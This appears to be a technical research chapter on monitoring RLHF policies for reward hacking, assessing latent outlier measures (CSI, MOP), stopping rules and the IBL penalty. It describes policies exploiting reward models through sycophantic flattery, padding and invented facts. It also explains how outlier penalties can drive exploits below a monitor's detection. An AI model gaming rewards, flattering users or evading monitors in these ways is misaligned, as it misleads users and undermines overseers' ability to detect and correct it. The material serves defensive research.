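An outlier monitor sorts responses by distance, but a developer wants to know which ones exploit the reward model. Suppose that a user asks why their bread didn't rise, and that the SFT model usually answers such questions in a short paragraph. The policy might write any of these responses:

| | Exploits the reward model | Deserves its reward |
|---|---|---|
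| Outlier | Caught exploit: one tip about yeast, then a dozen variations on "Happy baking!" | False alarm: a correct answer set out as a table of symptoms, causes and remedies |
| Not an outlier | Missed exploit: a paragraph that praises the user's instincts and approves the recipe without finding the fault | Normal answer: a paragraph suggesting that the yeast was old or the water too hot |

Most of the published evidence compares text like the repeated good wishes with text like the normal answer, so it provides little information about how often a monitor would flag the table or miss the flattery.

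### Causes of false alarms

The SFT reference set may be too narrow. In their training runs, Miao and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the wording vary between samples. SFT responses generated at a temperature of zero would vary less than the policy's responses, even before training. As calculated earlier, a spread only 15% wider in every direction makes MOP flag half of all responses. The developer can generate new SFT responses with the policy's exact settings, including its length limit, and check that the monitor flags about 1% of them.

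A change in the mix of prompts can also raise MOP. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the reference prompts, and the monitor flags 10% of SFT answers to them but only 0.5% of SFT answers to everything else. The overall rate is then about 1%. If half of the test prompts are coding questions, MOP rises to about 5% even though the policy hasn't changed. Running the SFT model on the same test prompts would reveal the problem, as would reporting MOP separately for each type of prompt.

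Real improvement is harder to rule out, because no amount of extra SFT data will include answers that the SFT model can't write. But a policy can improve substantially without triggering CSI. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's responses in 57% of comparisons with the SFT model on Anthropic-Helpful, and the SFT model's in 16%. CSI stayed low during InfoRM training on that dataset. However, the policy may have improved by writing the SFT model's better kinds of answer more often, not by learning a new style.

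A developer can test whether flagged responses are better than SFT responses by asking people or a strong model to compare the two on the same prompts, without revealing which is which. If the flagged responses win as often as the policy's other responses, the alarm is probably false.

### Causes of missed exploits

Flattery is a plausible example of an exploit inside the normal range. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little change in KL divergence. Its responses may not move far in the reward model's latent space either, if the SFT model already flatters users sometimes.

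Policies may even find exploits that resemble good answers before they find others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-4B against a language-model judge in a test environment called CHERRL, with a bonus added for one chosen feature. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. On health questions, the odds that a response contained a blessing phrase were about the same for successful and unsuccessful answers, and exploitation began around step 68. The odds of self-praise were only about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began around step 460. The pattern rests on six runs, and the paper did not measure latent distances. Still, a distance measure is likely to miss an exploit that resembles a good answer.

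Developers can look for these exploits more directly by editing responses. Wang and colleagues describe evaluator stress tests, which compare how much the reward changes after edits to a response's format with how much it changes after edits that damage its meaning. For the bread question, a developer could take an answer containing both praise and advice and score it once without the praise and once without the advice. If removing the praise lowers the reward more than removing the advice does, the reward model has an exploitable error, whether or not the response is an outlier in the latent space.

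An exploit can go undetected if the bottleneck discards the exploited feature, or if it keeps the feature but that feature already varies widely among SFT responses. The developer can check for both by adding flattery, padding and invented facts to the changes made in the earlier test of damaging SFT responses, and by recording the reward as well as the distance. The dangerous changes are those that raise the reward but barely move the representation.

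Factual errors belong on that list. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a trained policy was asked how people discovered that the Earth is round, and it wrote that Aristotle believed the Earth was a flat disk, when he actually argued that it was a sphere. We don't know whether the error earned extra reward, but the answer is fluent and relevant, so it would probably pass all three criteria that GPT-4 used to label exploits.

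Developers can add only the flaws they think of. Wang and colleagues warn that testing detectors on a fixed set of known exploits leaves them unable to catch new ones. They recommend training models to invent exploits for the tests.

These blind spots make a low MOP ambiguous. In 2025, Miao and colleagues found that MOP rose sharply late in InfoRM training when the bottleneck weight $\beta$ was below 0.1, but stayed low at 0.1 and above. They concluded that enough compression had eliminated overoptimisation. But compression that removed an exploited feature from the latent space could produce the same curve. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were best at 0.1, which supports their explanation at that setting. They could not have determined from MOP alone whether a stronger bottleneck was removing useful information.

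Slow drift is a problem for any rule that looks for sudden jumps. The stopping rule that Miao and colleagues propose for CSI triggers when the latest change is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If CSI rises by the same amount at every check, this ratio is always 1. If CSI grows by 20% at every check, the ratio is still only 5.8 after 30 checks, when CSI has reached 237 times its starting value.

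Some exploits spread slowly. In the CHERRL runs with a bonus for a rigid output format, the share of high-scoring responses in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus. In most CHERRL runs, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. To catch slow drift, a developer should always compare checkpoints with the original SFT responses, not with recent responses from the policy.

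### Why rare exploits are hard to detect

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose that it flags 90% of exploits and 1% of other responses. These are the expected results for 1,000 responses:

| Share of exploits | Exploits flagged | Other responses flagged | Share of flags that are right | MOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% | 1.2% |
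| 2% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 96% | 18.8% |

When 2% of responses are exploits, about 28 responses are flagged, 18 of them correctly, and the MOP of 2.8% is clearly above the 1% floor. When 0.2% are exploits, about 12 are flagged, only about 2 of them correctly, and the MOP of 1.2% is well within the range of 0.4% to 1.6% that sampling error produces for an unchanged policy. The signal is therefore weakest before the exploit has spread, when a warning would be most useful.

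Distinguishing that 1.2% from the 1% floor by two standard errors requires about 12,500 responses, even if the developer knows the floor exactly. A monitor that checks 1,000 responses every 20 steps would take 250 steps to collect that many, and the exploit might have become common by then.

The assumption that the monitor catches 90% of exploits is also generous. In 128 dimensions, an exploit would have to shift responses by about 8 standard deviations along one direction to be caught that often. With a shift of 4 standard deviations, the monitor would flag only about 9% of exploits. If 2% of responses contained this subtler exploit, MOP would again be about 1.2%, so a developer couldn't use MOP to tell it from a conspicuous exploit a tenth as common.

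Using the reward as well as the distance could make the flags more reliable. Suppose all the exploits are among the highest-scoring tenth of responses, and the monitor still flags 1% of the other responses there. If 0.2% of all responses are exploits, then for every 1,000 responses, that tenth contains 1.8 correct flags and about 1 false one. About 65% of the flags are then right, compared with 15% when the monitor checks all responses. Unusually good answers may also score highly, so a developer should first check the false-alarm rate on high-scoring SFT responses.

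At this scale, a developer can also read the flagged responses. They would learn more from finding that two of 12 responses end with the same odd phrase than from the difference between a MOP of 1.0% and 1.2%.

### Whether the alarm comes early

The lead time of an alarm is the number of training steps between the alarm and the start of the decline in quality:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{decline}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

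A positive lead time means the alarm came first. Wang and colleagues describe the outliers that CSI detects as "early indicators" of reward hacking. They cite the 2024 InfoRM paper, which does not measure lead time.

In that paper, Miao and colleagues call CSI's detection "timely" because the index jumped when outliers appeared, but the outliers could appear before or after quality starts to fall.

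The 2025 paper's curves for MOP and for win rates judged by GPT-4 come closer to answering the question. With the standard reward model, both got worse in roughly the same part of training, but Miao and colleagues do not report which began to change first.

Using MOP to decide when to stop training also produced a policy with a higher win rate than training to the end, so the alarm must have come before at least some of the damage. But it could still have come well after the win rate peaked, since stopping partway through a decline is better than continuing to the end.

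A simple model shows how the same monitor could warn early of a conspicuous exploit and late of a subtle one. Suppose that exploits start at 0.1% of responses and double every 40 steps, that each one lowers quality by 1 unit, and that other improvements raise average quality by 0.001 units per step. Average quality then peaks around step 235, when about 6% of responses are exploits. If the exploit is conspicuous and the monitor catches 90% of cases, MOP reaches 2% around step 140, which gives a trainer using that threshold about 95 steps of warning. If the exploit is subtle and the monitor catches only 9%, MOP reaches 2% around step 280, about 45 steps after the peak.

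*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a lead time for a different kind of signal. During training of a search agent, the number of search-and-read steps per task spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell. The paper suggests treating about one and a half times the usual number as a warning, although the best multiple will vary. This is evidence that behaviour can change before the reward does. In overoptimisation, however, the proxy reward keeps rising, so an alarm has to come before a decline in actual quality that the proxy reward doesn't show.

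### How to measure lead time

A direct test needs training runs with a known gold reward. The 2024 InfoRM simulations, for which Miao and colleagues did not report CSI, included runs in which it fell and others in which it kept rising. A researcher could repeat them and measure lead time as follows:

1. Choose the alarm thresholds on a separate set of runs and then leave them fixed.
2. Train many policies with different random seeds, including some whose quality never declines.
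3. At frequent checkpoints, record the gold reward, CSI and MOP, along with simpler signals such as response length and KL divergence.
4. Smooth the gold reward and find its peak, with an interval to reflect uncertainty about the exact step.
5. Report the lead time for each run, and count missed and false alarms separately.

The number of runs matters because the onset of exploitation varies even when the settings are identical. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack*, using 325 training runs on coding tasks. They predicted the median onset for a set of training settings from five runs, then tested the prediction on five more runs with the same settings. The average error was 24%, or nearly 100 steps for an onset around step 400, so a lead time of 50 steps in a single run would mean little.

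Whether an alarm counts as early also depends on how onset is defined. Deng and colleagues define it as the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits. This suits their aim of predicting when exploitation becomes dominant, but it would make a monitor look better than it is. In the simple model above, quality peaks when only 6% of responses are exploits, so an alarm could come long after the peak and still count as early.

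CHERRL accounts for uncertainty about the onset by giving an interval as well as a single estimate. It combines the gap between the proxy and clean rewards with the share of high-scoring responses that use the rewarded feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds on these measures and took the most common result as the onset, with the earliest and latest results as the limits of the interval. For self-praise on health questions, the interval ran only from step 460 to 466. For the slow-spreading format exploit, it ran from step 301 to 443, so no test could establish a lead time of a few dozen steps in that run.

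CHERRL also provides useful control runs. Two of its eight combinations of dataset and bonus produced no exploitation. In another run, the researchers trained the policy on health questions without a bonus, and its score on the HealthBench benchmark rose from 42.8 to 47.4. An alarm in that run would probably be a false alarm caused by real improvement. To use these runs as a test, a researcher would have to add InfoRM as a separate monitor.

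An average lead time could hide serious errors. Among the detectors CHERRL tested, a Claude Code agent using the Haiku model raised its alarm 302 steps before the onset in one run and 22 steps after the end of the onset interval in another. An alarm that comes hundreds of steps early may be a response to something harmless, and stopping training there would lose real progress. Researchers should check whether the flagged responses contain the exploit that later lowers quality. They should also report how far the gold reward at the alarm is below its peak, which measures the loss from stopping too early or too late.

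Such a test would need a modest amount of compute. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for their 325 runs, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. At the same average per run, 20 runs would take about 550 GPU hours, plus the compute needed to train InfoRM and calculate the signals.

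## Acting on an alarm

A developer can respond to an alarm in several ways, and it makes sense to try the least disruptive ones first. Reading some of the flagged responses takes an hour or two. Stopping the run gives up any improvement the remaining steps would have brought. Changing the settings means training again, and adding a penalty on outliers also makes the monitor less reliable.

### Reading the flagged responses

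If the run saves its checkpoints, training can continue while people read. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint if necessary, so the delay wastes only compute.

A small sample of flagged responses is enough, because exploits are much more common among them than among the policy's responses overall. Suppose that exploits make up 5% of the policy's responses and always lose to an SFT response to the same prompt, while the other responses win half the time. The policy's overall win rate is then 47.5%, and distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes 1,600 comparisons. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits and flags 1% of other responses, about 83% of the flagged responses are exploits, and the flagged group wins only 9% of the time, which twenty comparisons would clearly distinguish from 50%.

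In 2025, Miao and colleagues used a GPT-4 prompt that suits this job better than the one that lists three faults. It asks the judge to rank two answers to the same question as most people would, so the judge isn't limited to faults that someone thought of in advance. The researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour one position. In 2024, Miao and colleagues noted that GPT-4's win rates also depend on the prompt's structure, so a developer should settle on the wording before training starts. A model judge may favour flattery as much as the reward model does, which is a reason for people to read at least some of the sample.

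If the flagged responses share a fault, the next step is to find out how common it is among all responses, including those the monitor didn't flag. If the flagged responses are good, it is safer to keep the original reference set and give the new kind of response its own mean and threshold than to add the responses to the set to stop the alarm. Adding responses repeatedly would let the reference set drift along with the policy.

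### Stopping at a jump in CSI

The 2024 InfoRM paper includes an automatic stopping rule. If $C_t$ is the value of CSI at check $t$, the rule calculates the latest change as a multiple of the average earlier change:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{|C_t - C_{t-1}|}{\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}|C_i - C_{i-1}|}$$

Training stops when $\epsilon_t$ exceeds 10. Because the rule uses only the run's own history, it works whatever the units of CSI are. These are its results on three invented runs:

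| Successive changes in CSI | Latest change divided by earlier average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 30 | 30 / 2.5 = 12 | Stop |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 / 20 = 1 | Continue |
| 2, 3, 2, 3, 20, 50 | 20 / 2.5 = 8, then 50 / 6 = 8.3 | Continue |

The steady climb never triggers the rule, although CSI rises by 100 in that run and by only 40 in the run that stops. In the third run, CSI jumps by 70 over two checks, but the first part of the jump raises the average that the second part is compared with. If the developer had checked half as often, the changes would have been 5, 5 and 70, and the ratio of 14 would have stopped the run. More frequent checks can therefore make this rule less sensitive.

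The rule is also unreliable at the start of a run. At the first check it has no earlier change to divide by, and at the second it has only one, which may be tiny by chance. If CSI fluctuates at random around a constant level, the second change is more than ten times the first in about 6% of runs. A developer should wait for several checks before switching the rule on. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a sudden fall in CSI would also stop training.

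Miao and colleagues chose the threshold of 10 empirically and published the algorithm without results from using it. Adding a fixed upper limit on CSI, set from repeated samples of SFT responses, would catch steady climbs in it.

### Stopping when MOP rises

Miao and colleagues tested early stopping with MOP on Llama2-7B trained against a standard reward model. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the SFT model on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. The early-stopped policy did substantially better than one trained to the end and also beat one trained with a KL penalty.

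The second result is less impressive than it sounds because the KL penalty was a weak baseline on Anthropic-Helpful, where it had made Llama2-7B worse. The penalty had worked best on harmlessness prompts, which this test didn't include. The paper also doesn't specify how large a rise in MOP triggered the stop.

A more serious gap is that the experiment didn't include a run stopped at an arbitrary earlier step. The standard policy's win rate fell markedly late in training, so many earlier stopping points would have beaten the final one. The experiment therefore supports stopping early, but it doesn't show how much MOP helped in choosing when to stop.

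### Stopping on held-out scores

A developer can also base the decision on a direct measure of quality, by scoring the policy on held-out tasks at regular intervals. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a rule for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. The rule ends a job when the job's evaluation score has fallen at two checks in a row, then keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

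They tested the rule in a simulator with 200 fine-tuning jobs, 80% of which used RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest it kept improving. The comparison included a rule that stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point, which is the baseline missing from the MOP experiment:

| Stopping rule | Overoptimised jobs stopped | Other jobs stopped | Share of stops that were right |
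|---|---|---|---|
| Two straight falls in score (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |

The "other jobs" include kinds of fine-tuning that never overoptimise in the simulator. If all of EvalStop's mistakes were on RLHF jobs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy RLHF jobs.

EvalStop caught nearly every overoptimised job, but not always early. With a check after every 15% of a job, 27% of all processor time still went on training past the peak, compared with 34.5% when nothing stopped the jobs. Checking after every 5% reduced this to 18%. When the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.12, comparable to the smaller declines, EvalStop caught only 70% of overoptimised jobs, and 81% of its stops were right.

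The simulator drew the score curves from formulas, without using a language model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs. Their simulated healthy jobs also favoured the stopping rule, because their quality never levelled off. If true quality is flat and each check has independent random error, two straight falls will occur by chance in about half of runs with 6 checks, and in more than 99% of runs with 30. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the rule would often stop a slowly improving run too. Requiring falls larger than the normal variation between checks would prevent most of these mistakes.

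Unlike MOP, a held-out score wouldn't lead the developer to stop training a policy that had changed a great deal but stayed good. However, it costs more and is only as reliable as whatever produces it. The developer can combine the two methods by calculating MOP on every batch and running an extra evaluation when it rises, while keeping some scheduled evaluations for exploits that MOP misses. Since any alarm may come after the peak, it is also worth evaluating several saved checkpoints before deciding which to keep.

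### Choosing settings with the monitor

If a run has gone wrong, the developer may want to train again with different settings. Miao and colleagues used MOP to choose the weight $\gamma$ of the IBL penalty described below, as they had for the bottleneck weight $\beta$. For both weights, MOP rose late in training at values below 0.1 and stayed low at values of 0.1 and above. They recommend $\gamma = 0.1$ because a larger value would leave the policy less freedom. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were also highest at $\gamma = 0.1$.

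This takes a full training run for each setting. The rise in MOP came late, so short trial runs would probably have made every setting look safe.

MOP also can't identify the best value of $\gamma$. The penalty acts directly on the distance that MOP measures, so a large enough $\gamma$ will keep MOP low even if it prevents the policy from improving. At most, MOP can rule out values that are too small. To choose among the rest, the developer needs win rates from people or a judge that reads the text.

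### Penalising outliers

IBL stands for information bottleneck latent regularisation. Instead of waiting for outliers to appear, it makes them less rewarding during training. The policy maximises

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(s)\,\big]$$

where $D(s)$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the response's latent representation from the SFT responses. This has the form of the worst-case reward derived earlier, with $\gamma$ controlling the degree of pessimism.

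A KL penalty discourages any change in token probabilities, even one that only leads to a harmless change of wording. IBL allows the wording to change freely as long as the response's representation stays near those of the SFT responses. Miao and colleagues argue that this gives the policy more room to improve.

IBL also takes little compute. The developer calculates the SFT mean and covariance once. Each response then takes on the order of $k^2$ operations, where $k$ is the number of latent dimensions, or about 16,000 for 128 dimensions. Miao and colleagues compare this with the vocabulary size, 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, which determines how much compute a KL penalty takes. With 256 dimensions, $k^2$ is about 66,000, so by that count alone IBL doesn't always take less compute. But a KL penalty repeats its calculation for every token, while IBL needs only one per response. A KL penalty also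 requires running the SFT model on each response. IBL needs no extra model run if InfoRM supplies the reward, because InfoRM has already produced the representation.

The table shows the percentages of comparisons that the Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and IBL won, tied and lost, as judged by GPT-4.

| Prompts | Against InfoRM alone | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
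| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 |

Compared with InfoRM alone, IBL clearly helped on the two safety-related sets and hardly at all on the others. The 4-point lead on Anthropic-Helpful would need about 1,300 prompts to reach two standard errors. IBL was only slightly better than the KL penalty on the safety-related sets but much better on the helpfulness prompts. The simplest explanation is that both penalties prevented the decline on harmlessness prompts, but the KL penalty also held back improvement elsewhere.

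The other three models gave similar results. On Anthropic-Harmless, IBL led InfoRM alone by 15 to 26 points and InfoRM with a KL penalty by 4 to 6. Miao and colleagues had tuned the KL coefficient over eight values from 0.0001 to 1, so the KL policies were not a weak baseline. In the lower-risk test with twice as many helpfulness prompts, IBL led InfoRM alone on Anthropic-Harmless by only 9 points, as we would expect if IBL helps mainly by preventing overoptimisation.

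The value $\gamma = 0.1$ may not suit another reward model, because its effect depends on how steeply the reward rises with distance. Suppose an exploit adds 0.05 points for every standard deviation by which it shifts a response along one direction. In 128 dimensions, with $\gamma = 0.1$, the penalised reward peaks at a shift of about 6.5 standard deviations, just past the point where MOP flags half of the responses. If the exploit adds 0.1 points or more per standard deviation, the penalised reward keeps rising however far the response shifts. Penalising the squared distance would always limit the shift, but it would also penalise an excellent but unusual answer more heavily.

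At any value of $\gamma$, the penalty may also lower the reward for excellent answers that happen to be outliers. Someone can read a response that a monitor has flagged and dismiss a false alarm, but a penalty lowers the reward immediately, and nobody learns what the policy would have written without it. One compromise is to penalise only the distance beyond a threshold that 99% of held-out SFT responses fall within. This would leave ordinary variation unpenalised, but it still needs testing.

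### Why the penalty weakens the monitor

Without IBL, a rise in MOP is a side effect of whatever the policy does to earn reward, but IBL also trains the policy to keep the distance small. The policy can do this by giving up exploitation or by switching to exploits that look ordinary in the latent space, and MOP falls in both cases.

Suppose a policy has found two exploits. Repeated good wishes earn a reward of 5.0 at a distance of 16, and flattery earns 4.8 at a distance of 11.3, which is typical of SFT responses in 128 dimensions. Without a penalty, the good wishes earn more, and MOP rises as they spread. With a penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ per unit of distance, the good wishes earn 3.40 and flattery earns 3.67. The policy switches to flattery, and MOP returns to its normal level of 1% even if every response is now an exploit.

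Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a similar problem in a small training run. Direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning cut its use of terms related to reward hacking by 61%, but the share of exploits it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

MOP stayed low throughout training with IBL, which Miao and colleagues treat as confirmation that the penalty works. Because IBL penalises large distances, the low values show only that the policy learned to avoid them. The win rates and the smaller number of responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacking are better evidence, because GPT-4 read the text and the policy wasn't trained to satisfy it. So IBL probably reduces the three faults on GPT-4's list. Miao and colleagues did not test whether flattery or code gaming became more common under the penalty.

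Using MOP to choose settings has the same effect, but weaker. A developer who trains 20 policies and keeps the one with the lowest MOP will favour policies without exploits, but also policies whose exploits MOP can't detect. Restarting a run until no alarm sounds favours the same two kinds of policy.

A developer who uses IBL therefore needs a second monitor that is not used in the reward, the stopping rule or the choice of settings. A second InfoRM trained on the same preferences would be a poor choice because it would probably miss many of the same exploits. Last-layer uncertainty from a standard reward model is more independent, though it shares any bias in the preference labels.

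The most independent check is for people or a strong judge to read responses chosen at random. They can no longer rely on MOP to choose the sample, because it may not flag the remaining exploits. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it. If it appears in 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.
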